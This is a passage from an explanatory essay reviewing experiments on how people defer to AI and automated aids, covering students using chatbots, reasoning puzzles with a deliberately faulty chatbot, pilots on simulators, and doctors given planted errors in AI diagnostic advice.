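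But multiplication gives the same result in either direction. Suppose that people who are poor at critical thinking offload more, and therefore use AI more. That chain also predicts −0.54, so it fits the survey exactly as well as Gerlich's. The calculation can show that a causal story is consistent with the data, but not which way the causes run.

A third factor could also explain both heavy use of answers and weaker skills. Maier and colleagues found that people who said they enjoyed complex problems asked the assistant for fewer complete answers and did better on the test they took without it. A survey of those people would show that heavy users of answers have weaker skills, even if the answers had done them no harm. Random assignment avoids this problem by spreading people who enjoy complex problems evenly across the groups.

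Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people in knowledge-based jobs. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. Many said they spent less time producing material and more time checking it and fitting it to the task.

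This study is about effort on particular tasks and didn't measure ability. Less effort can be sensible, since someone who asks an AI tool to tidy a list's formatting has little to think critically about. The pattern is more worrying if people's confidence in the tool is misplaced, but the survey didn't independently check the quality of the AI's work.

Surveys about AI also depend on people knowing how they use it and admitting it. Rismanchian and colleagues describe an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it.

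### Skills and basic capacities

In the review discussed earlier, Cash and colleagues distinguish the loss of particular skills from the loss of basic capacities such as working memory. The Turkish exam, the fraction problems and the reading questions all measured skills. None of the experiments tested whether people could hold fewer things in mind after using a chatbot, or had more trouble concentrating on an unrelated task, although people often cite these studies as evidence that AI is weakening the mind in general.

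Persistence is harder to classify. If people who use chatbots become quicker to give up on everything, the harm would extend beyond fractions. Liu and colleagues found more skipping in both maths and reading, which might suggest a general effect, but each participant practised and was tested on the same kind of task. An experiment that gave people AI help with fractions and then tested their persistence on a crossword would be more informative.

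### Hints, first attempts and feedback

The harm seems to depend heavily on whether the chatbot gives students answers or helps them find answers themselves. The trial of GPT Tutor is the best evidence for hints, because researchers randomly assigned classes to use it. GPT Tutor prevented the drop in exam scores, though students with textbooks did just as well.

*One Click Away* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a larger trial, which ran for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly chosen students used the learning site Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their daily remedial maths sessions. The schools had Khanmigo set up to coach students rather than give answers. Over a school year, the students improved by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, a small but worthwhile gain. Since this is similar to the gains from Khan Academy practice, the exercises may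 have contributed more than the chatbot.

Hints have drawbacks too. Maier and colleagues cite earlier research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker students and made them more dependent on the system. Students who dislike a tutor that only gives hints can also open an ordinary chatbot in another window. Rismanchian and colleagues recommend that teachers set problems that are hard to paste into a chatbot, but concede that this will work less well as AI systems learn to read graphs and operate a web browser.

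Another approach is to have students try a problem alone before they get help. The best evidence for this predates chatbots. In *Productive Failure in Learning Math*, Kapur (2014) found in two randomised experiments that students who tried problems before a teacher explained the method understood the concept better, and applied it better to new problems, than students who heard the explanation first. Both groups carried out the procedure about equally well. A chatbot's explanation might work the same way as a teacher's if the student actually tries first.

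The third approach tells students how they are using the chatbot, without changing the chatbot itself. In an experiment that Maier and colleagues ran in August 2026, participants received a note after each practice problem describing how they had used the chatbot. The note also suggested something they might notice about their own understanding on the next problem, but it didn't tell them to ask for less help.

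People who saw the note asked for complete answers on about one problem in nine, compared with one in six among people who had the assistant but no note. They also scored between five and six percentage points higher on the later test without AI. About the same proportion of people asked for at least one complete answer with or without the note, so its effect seems to have come after people had first tried it. After asking for one complete answer, people without the note asked for the next one too 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with the note.

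These results are promising but fragile. The researchers had announced in advance that they would test only for improvement, which makes statistical significance easier to reach. Both main results would have narrowly missed the usual threshold under the more common test, which allows for a change in either direction. The note also did not make people detectably better at predicting their own test scores. People who saw the note without the reward scheme scored 67% on the test, compared with 65% for people who had practised without any AI.

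## Reasoning puzzles with an assistant that is sometimes wrong

Most of the schoolwork experiments took the chatbot away to test what people could do alone. Researchers who want to test whether people notice a chatbot's mistakes have to leave it in place and make it give wrong answers. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on cognitive surrender that did this, with 1,372 people in total.

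### Fast thinking, slow thinking and a rigged chatbot

Each person got seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions that Shane Frederick published in 2005. In the best known, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but that would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

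Shaw and Nave used reworded versions of the puzzles because many people have already seen the originals. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) also tries to solve this problem.

Psychologists use these puzzles to separate two kinds of thinking, which Daniel Kahneman made famous as System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast and effortless, and System 2 is slow and takes work. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave illustrates System 1 with adding two and two, and System 2 with multiplying 1,347 by 12. System 1 produces the 10-cent answer, and noticing that the prices don't add up takes some System 2 thinking.

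Shaw and Nave propose that AI is now a System 3, a source of reasoning outside the brain that people can use alongside intuition (System 1) and deliberation (System 2) or instead of them. They distinguish offloading, in which a person hands over part of the work but keeps thinking about the problem, from surrender, in which she adopts the AI's answer without checking it. Their definition of offloading is narrower than most psychologists'.

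The first experiment took place in a university laboratory. Of the 359 participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, with a short, confident explanation either way. It answered other questions normally.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles it got right and 31.5% of those it got wrong. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which they never opened it. When they did consult it, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Access also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

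The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, usually by giving the same tempting answer as the faulty chatbot. If the people who consulted it would have done about as well alone, then out of 100 puzzles on which it gave a wrong answer, they would have got about 54 wrong anyway. With its help, they got at least 80 wrong. The chatbot therefore caused roughly 26 of the errors, which is still a lot, and confirmed mistakes that people would have made anyway in the other cases.

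### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on all but one of the puzzles, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit reduced accuracy on the puzzle without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. People with the time limit who used the chatbot at least twice still solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right, far more than people solved alone with no time limit. When it was wrong, they solved 12.1%, compared with 20.4% for chatbot users with no time limit.

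People in a hurry opened the chatbot slightly less often than people who had plenty of time, and when they did open it, they followed its wrong answers about as often. Shaw and Nave had expected them to rely on it more. Some of the fall in accuracy came from people who ran out of time, because the researchers marked their answers wrong.

The third experiment offered about half of its 450 participants 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. These participants also found out after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people without payment or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they hadn't simply stopped trusting it. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

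In the second experiment, 170 people opened the chatbot once or never. They did about as well as the chatbot users on a short intelligence test, but they trusted AI less and tended to enjoy hard thinking slightly more. In the first and second experiments, chatbot users who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. Users who scored higher on the intelligence test followed fewer of its mistakes in the first experiment, but not detectably fewer in the second.

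### The break-even point

In the first experiment, right advice raised accuracy by more than wrong advice lowered it. Access to a chatbot can therefore help on average even if the chatbot is often wrong. Call the share of puzzles it gets right *p*. People with access then solve 71.0% of the puzzles in that share and 31.5% of the rest, and they break even with people working alone when

71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) = 45.8

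*p* = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) ≈ 0.36

On these figures, access to the chatbot raises average accuracy whenever the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time. Even with the rigged chatbot, which was right about half the time, people solved about 51% of puzzles on average, compared with 45.8% without access.

Shaw and Nave don't give a break-even point, but their third experiment supplies the numbers for two more:

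| Group | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People who received payment and feedback needed a better chatbot to benefit from it, because they did much better alone and bad advice could therefore hurt their performance more. Their break-even point is only a rough estimate, since each of them solved just one puzzle without the chatbot.

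The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious and ignores both the time people save and the practice they miss. Its biggest assumption is that people would consult and follow a chatbot that was right 36% or 95% of the time exactly as they did one that was right half the time.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people respond to an assistant's record of being right or wrong. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued only for right answers with some participants and only for wrong answers with others.

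When participants learnt the correct answer after each conversation, they took a reliable model's advice 67% of the time and an unreliable model's advice 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the model's record made no difference.

So the assumption that people's behaviour doesn't change seems roughly right when nobody tells them the correct answers, at least over a handful of conversations. This is worrying because people may keep following an assistant that is well below the break-even point. When people get quick feedback, they can abandon a bad assistant, so the calculation overstates the harm it does.

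### Is deferring a failure of reason?

Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a system with a better record can be the best policy. Nave told The Capitol Forum that it makes sense to surrender if the AI is right. But people have to decide whether to defer before they know if the AI is right, so it is more useful to consider whether it is right often enough.

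Copying every answer from a chatbot raises a person's score if the chatbot is right more often than she would be alone, so whether it helps depends on the person. Frederick found that students at MIT solved an average of 2.18 of the three original puzzles (73%), while students at the University of Toledo solved 0.57 (19%), according to *What does the CRT measure?* (Levy, 2022). Copying a chatbot that was right half the time would have lowered the average MIT student's score and greatly raised the average Toledo student's.

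Levy argues that even people who fail these puzzles without a chatbot may be reasoning well. The wording of the bat-and-ball puzzle seems to suggest 10 cents, and people usually do well to accept that kind of hint. He compares people who give the wrong answer to a detective who follows misleading evidence to the wrong culprit. His argument applies more strongly to Shaw and Nave's participants, because the chatbot stated its answer outright and they had no particular reason to suspect that someone had tampered with it.

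But a detective usually can't check his conclusion in ten seconds, whereas someone who hears that the ball costs 10 cents only has to add up the prices. People who received payment and feedback rejected wrong answers twice as often as those who didn't, which suggests that many in the second group could have caught the mistake if they had tried. The puzzles may be harder than they look, though. Levy cites a study in which people chose from four answers, with the tempting one removed, and still got 27% wrong.

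Many participants therefore had good reason to ask the chatbot and generally trust it, but skipping an easy check is harder to defend, at least when the answer matters.

Even when deferring is a sensible policy, people may not know which of their answers are wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people followed the assistant's right answers only 13 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. In the third, they were about equally confident after good and bad advice. Similarly, in Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the model was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth. On the last question, which the researchers chose because the participant was unsure of it, average confidence rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

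The loan officer could be in the same position. If she follows the score, she may make fewer mistakes than she would alone, but not realize that refusing the baker is one of them.

### Other questions and better assistants

One objection to Shaw and Nave's experiments is that the puzzles were built to mislead, and the chatbot's wrong answers pushed people towards a mistake they already found tempting. Results from other kinds of question therefore matter. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer, and some had access to AI advice that was almost always wrong.

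In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask it. In the third, access to AI reduced the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. Paying people 10 cents for a right answer and charging them 10 cents for a wrong one made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still did worse than people without it.

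Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, since the advice was so bad. But the participants didn't know that, and it wasn't foolish to expect an AI to know the answers. When the researchers tried several leading models, they often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The experiments do show that people defer even without a trick question. The errors are also harder to catch, because people can check an answer to the bat-and-ball problem by adding up the prices but can't work out the colour of a uniform they have forgotten.

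Another objection is that ordinary assistants don't get half of such puzzles wrong. Shaw and Nave had to instruct theirs to make these mistakes, and current models would presumably make few of them. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) used models without such instructions. People answered questions, read an AI's analysis and could then change their answers. Average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. With GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, people corrected a wrong answer in 25.6% of cases and abandoned a right one in 2.4%.

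This objection is a good reason not to treat the 15-point loss from wrong advice as a forecast of how chatbots will affect people's accuracy. It is weaker against the finding that people miss errors, since people have less reason to check a chatbot that is nearly always right, as with homework.

No independent team appears to have repeated Shaw and Nave's experiment exactly. Shaw and Nave reproduced the main pattern in their second and third experiments, and the work on film details and persuasive advisers found results in the same direction using different tasks.

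### Surrender and automation bias

Researchers already called acting on a machine's wrong advice a commission error. Shaw and Nave argue that automation bias covers specific errors, while surrender is a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating. The ideas do differ, because someone who copies a correct answer without thinking has surrendered but hasn't made an error.

The experiments don't measure the difference between surrender and offloading well. Across the cases in which people consulted a faulty chatbot, Shaw and Nave counted following its answer as surrender (73.2%) and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected its answer but got the puzzle wrong. Someone who works on the puzzle and reaches the same wrong answer as the chatbot before opening it to check counts as having surrendered, although she did think about it.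 Someone who ignores the chatbot's answer and solves the puzzle herself counts as having offloaded, although she left very little of the thinking to the chatbot. To tell surrender from offloading, researchers would need to know what people did before they answered, for example by asking them to show their working.

The case for a third system of thought is also incomplete. Shaw and Nave had no group that could consult a human, so their results might have been much the same if participants had consulted a friend who was good at puzzles. Jones and colleagues compared the two and found that people took a language model's advice 83% of the time and another person's 65%. This suggests that people defer more to AI, but it doesn't establish that they think differently when they do.

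The stakes in all these experiments were low. Twenty cents gave participants little reason to check an answer, and their mistakes harmed nobody else. Larger rewards might make people more careful, but experiments with pilots and doctors are a better guide to how people act when a mistake could kill someone.

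## Wrong advice in the cockpit and the clinic

Pilots were taking advice from fallible computers decades before chatbots existed, and much of the early research on automation bias was about flying. But one of the most influential experiments in that research tested students on a fairly crude simulator.

### A simulated flight

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested whether people with an automated aid miss things they would have noticed without one. They gave 80 students a screen divided into quarters. In one quarter, the students used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. In another, they watched four gauges and pressed a button when a needle entered a red zone. In a third, they pressed a button each time they passed a marked point on a map.

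The last quarter was for messages from an automated aid, which only half of the students had. The messages reported events on the gauges and the map and gave instructions for responding to them. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

Over eight short flights, the aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The average numbers of correct responses below come from Skitka's report to NASA, except for the 6.0, which is the total minus the other figures.

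| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions (commission errors), even though the gauges and map in front of them showed the errors. Almost a quarter followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

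Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it. They gained about eleven correct responses where the aid worked and lost about six on the twelve events it got wrong. The claim in the 1999 abstract that people without the aid out-performed people with it is true of those twelve events, but not of the full set.

In the same figures, each event the aid handled correctly raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points, and each one it got wrong lowered accuracy by about 52. An aid would therefore have to be right about 80% of the time to break even, if people used it in the same way. That is far higher than the 36% for Shaw and Nave's chatbot on the reasoning puzzles. The students could read the gauges well without help, so bad advice could lower their accuracy more.

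The students followed the aid's wrong instructions even though they underrated it, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who agreed afterwards that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds. They may have paid less attention because they thought the job was no longer theirs, or they may have wanted an excuse for having done badly.

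### The engine that wasn't on fire

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) described simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

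The pilots endorsed a rule that they had just broken. They didn't argue that a real fire may not leave much time for checking, though that is some reason to act at once on a fire warning.

They may not have known that they had broken it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in a simulated cockpit with computerised displays and found that the pilots were likely to "remember" seeing signs that had not been there, if they would have expected to see them. Asking people to explain their decisions may therefore not reveal how they made them, because a pilot can honestly report having checked the other indicators and seen signs that they never showed.

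In an experiment described in Skitka's report to NASA, 144 students flew either alone or in pairs, with both members of a pair responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made as many errors as the students flying alone. One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the work. According to Aviation Today, people loaf in the same way when their partner is a computer.

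The experiment also compared three ways of briefing students. Students told they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges followed 64% of its wrong ones. Those told they must check followed 55%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Explaining automation bias and describing both errors helped, but students in that group still followed 43%. Adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen message had no detectable effect.

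### Accountable for what?

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people make fewer errors when they expect to have to justify their actions. They used the same kind of flight task and varied what the students would have to answer for. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors, but those accountable for their response speed or target tracking did not.

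If the loan officer's manager reviews how many letters she signs in an hour, the officer is accountable in the ordinary sense, since she has to explain her numbers and may lose her bonus. But that kind of accountability gives her no reason to read the baker's file, and some reason to skip it, because reading it would slow her down.

Later work with students suggests the same. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an automated decision aid. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students whom the researchers had made accountable.

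The results for pilots are less encouraging. When Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable and not others, it had no significant effect on their performance. Perhaps airline pilots already expect to answer for their flying, so a researcher's instructions add little. Pilots in either group who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only when they looked back through the data, so it is a weaker finding than the instructions' lack of effect. Conscientious pilots might both feel more accountable and check more, in which case making the others feel accountable might change nothing.

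### Where attention goes

Motivation can't be the whole explanation, because motivated people also miss things. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, whose 2010 review found automation bias in both experts and novices, attributed it mainly to how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to do takes attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. Usually nothing goes wrong, so she learns to check it less and less often. Noticing a failure makes her more watchful again, but she is less likely to notice one if she has stopped looking.

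This accounts well for omission errors, which come from not looking. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that attention also plays a part in commission errors, since people can look straight at a reading without taking it in. Of the two loan officers described earlier, one never opened the file and the other read it but deferred to the score. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, a third officer could open the file and look over fifteen years of punctual repayments without registering any of them, and she would probably still believe she had checked.

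One result from the 1999 experiment fits this explanation less well. If the students with the aid had neglected the gauges to concentrate on the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than those without it, but their tracking was not detectably better. They didn't find the task any easier either. They seem to have attended less to the gauges without attending more to anything else.

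### Mammograms and chest X-rays

Unlike students at a simulator, doctors have years of training in the subject the machine advises on. If expertise protects people from bad advice, doctors should show that protection.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The researchers had in fact made the ratings up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

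| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These alarming drops overstate the harm from bad advice, because the radiologists never rated the mammograms without a suggestion. The gap between the columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help that right ones presumably gave on some mammograms, and the study doesn't show how much is due to each. Also, nearly a third of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that bad for long.

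A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on brain scans, with and without an AI program that sometimes marked harmless features as suspicious. Without the program, inexperienced readers correctly judged such cases unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they did so in only seven. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Thirty readings per group is not many, but expertise does seem to protect against some kinds of bad advice, perhaps especially when an expert can dismiss a false mark by looking at it.

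Showing people how a program reached its prediction might also protect them from wrong advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, along with chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Some cases came with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance so that it tended to diagnose pneumonia in very old patients. Accuracy on those cases fell to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. When the researchers added pictures showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

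The pictures should have revealed that the model was unreliable, since they showed it using parts of the image that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. But a doctor has to study an explanation to notice such a problem, and that takes attention she is already short of. In an accompanying editorial, Rohan Khera and colleagues expected the usual time pressures of clinical work to make such errors worse.

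### A chatbot's second opinion

Those programs read images and gave brief outputs. A chatbot can discuss a whole case and argue fluently for its diagnosis. Doctors can learn about its weaknesses beforehand and choose whether to consult it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested doctors who had all of these advantages in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

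The 44 doctors worked in Pakistan and had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with the usual medical references, but didn't have to. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the six patients. Three doctors who didn't know which group each participant was in then scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

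Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those who received planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. The doctors who received the errors also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

Half of the cases had no planted error, so the effect on the faulty cases was probably larger than the average. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, the doctors must have lost about 28 points on each faulty one. Also, only about 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

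The trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to make doctors reliable at catching a chatbot's errors. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course, and untrained doctors might have done even worse.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

This result may not be specific to AI, since wrong information from any source could make doctors do worse. A misleading referral letter or a confident but mistaken senior colleague can also lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. On this view, the trial measured the effect of misinformation on diagnosis, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for that effect.

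The trial can't resolve this objection, because both groups received advice and all of it came from a chatbot. Researchers would need another group of doctors who receive the same errors in the same words but believe that a human colleague wrote them. If those doctors also lost about 14 points, the objection would hold. If they lost only five, the other nine would be due to the advice coming from a machine. A further group with no advice would show how much of the 14-point loss came from the errors and how much came from missing the help that correct advice gave the other doctors. The mammogram study also lacked these comparison groups.

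Before doctors had chatbots, Susanne Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave doctors chest X-rays with written advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system. Wrong advice made the doctors' diagnoses worse whether they were told it came from a human or an AI, although radiologists thought less of the advice when they believed it came from an AI.

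That supports the objection, at least for short notes about X-rays. It is also compatible with the simulator experiments, which mainly showed that people with an aid stop watching their instruments. A doctor reading a written case has all the facts in front of her and nothing to monitor. But it doesn't make a chatbot's errors any safer for patients. A colleague who gives bad advice misleads the few doctors who ask him, and they may soon learn to ask someone else, while a fault in a widely used chatbot can reach thousands of doctors on the same day.

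The timing of the advice may also matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes work in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it first. The effect was particularly strong among physicians who first read an explanation by a language model. A simple precaution would be for doctors to write down their own diagnosis before opening the chatbot. They would then have to do the whole diagnosis themselves each time, though, and the hospital may have bought the system to avoid that work.

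### Warnings next to the advice

A hospital could tell doctors which advice to doubt instead of asking them to be careful with all of it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a second randomised trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The trial used six written cases and 72 doctors with AI training, who could consult recommendations from GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model. Three of the recommendations again contained deliberate, serious errors.

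One group of doctors saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, next to each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

So the warnings probably helped, but the benefit could be anything from trivial to very large. Comparing the 7.6 points with the 14 lost in the earlier trial doesn't show that warnings undo half of the damage, because this trial used a different chatbot and had no group with error-free advice. The doctors with warnings received the general accuracy figure and the traffic lights together, so nobody knows which of them helped. The traffic lights seem more likely to have helped, because a doctor can't tell from a general figure which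 of the six recommendations to distrust.

The planted errors may have made the warnings look more effective than they would be in a hospital. A person deliberately altered the recommendations, so other language models had a good chance of detecting the errors. A chatbot's own mistake may have a cause that other models share, such as a misleading passage in the medical literature they were all trained on. Those models might then miss the mistake and show a green light. A doctor who has learned to rely on the lights would have even less reason to look for the error.

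If the lights are accurate, however, the hospital could withhold any recommendation that gets a red light. That would prevent some errors, but it would also shift part of the decision about what to consider from the doctor to three more language models.

All of these trials used written cases, in which someone has already selected the relevant facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on chatbots and diagnosis comes from such cases. With a real patient, an early wrong suggestion might change which questions the doctor asks, so the evidence against it might never come up.

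### Good advice that doctors don't take

The danger discussed so far is that people accept too much advice. Under-reliance, the opposite mistake, also harms patients, and experiments that plant errors in the advice are poorly suited to detecting it.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave 50 American doctors either GPT-4 and the usual references or the references alone. They planted no errors in GPT-4's advice. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. But GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher on the same cases than the doctors who had only the references.

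The doctors may have ignored the chatbot's good answers, or they may not have known how to get them. A doctor who asks a narrow question instead of giving the chatbot the whole case may never see the answer that scored so well. Language models also have an advantage on written cases because no physical examination is needed.

Radiologists have less of this excuse, since image-reading programs give them a prediction without prompting. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists were no more accurate on average when they saw an AI program's predictions for chest X-rays, although the program was more accurate than most of them. They gave its predictions too little weight relative to their own readings, and they treated the two as independent evidence when they weren't. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow on a lung and thinks it is probably pneumonia. If the program then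 reports pneumonia because of the same shadow, she has learned less than she would from a blood test that pointed to pneumonia, but she may become just as confident.

A meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields that measured how well people and AI systems did alone and together. The combination usually beat the people alone, but on average it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, looked more promising. Adding the AI system tended to help when people were better than it, but when the system was better, adding people tended to make its results worse.

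The better of the two is a demanding standard, because researchers can pick it after seeing the results, whereas a hospital has to guess in advance. Still, clinical studies seem to show much the same thing. According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. Medical Economics also reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject have found algorithm aversion, a tendency to override a program's advice even after hearing that the program is more accurate, and that highly trained experts show it most.

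Together with the mammogram study, this suggests that experience has two effects. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, but the same confidence in their own judgement probably makes experts reject more correct ones too. Telling doctors to trust AI less would therefore prevent some errors and cause others. Doctors need to be able to tell good advice from bad, which the participants in most of these experiments did not do very well.

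### The price of a final say

Suppose an AI system alone gets 90% of diagnoses right, a doctor alone gets 80%, and a doctor who sees the system's advice before making the final decision gets 85%. Out of 1,000 patients, the doctor alone would misdiagnose 200, the doctor with advice 150, and the system alone 100. A hospital could truthfully report that the AI's advice prevented 50 errors, even though letting the doctor make the final decision led to 50 more errors than using the system alone.

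The system gets 900 answers right and 100 wrong. Suppose the doctor corrects 40 of the wrong answers but replaces 90 of the right ones with mistakes of her own. The pair then gets 900 + 40 − 90 = 850 right, 50 fewer than the system alone. Although she corrects 40% of the system's errors and overturns only 10% of its correct answers, she does more harm than good because the system gives nine times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

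In general, let *a* be the share of cases the system gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *s* the share of its correct answers that she spoils. The pair's accuracy is

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

which is higher than the system's accuracy, *a*, only if

*c* / *s* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

To improve on a system that is right 90% of the time, the doctor has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. In the example she is four times as likely, which would only break even with a system that is right 80% of the time. To improve on one that is right 99% of the time, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

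Giving the doctor the final say can be made to improve results. If she still caught 40 errors but overturned only 27 correct answers, the pair would get 913 right, more than the system alone. This is the argument for warning doctors about particular recommendations rather than advising them to be sceptical in general. A doctor who doubts everything a little more will catch more errors but also overturn more correct answers, whereas an accurate traffic light directs her doubts to the recommendations most likely to be wrong.

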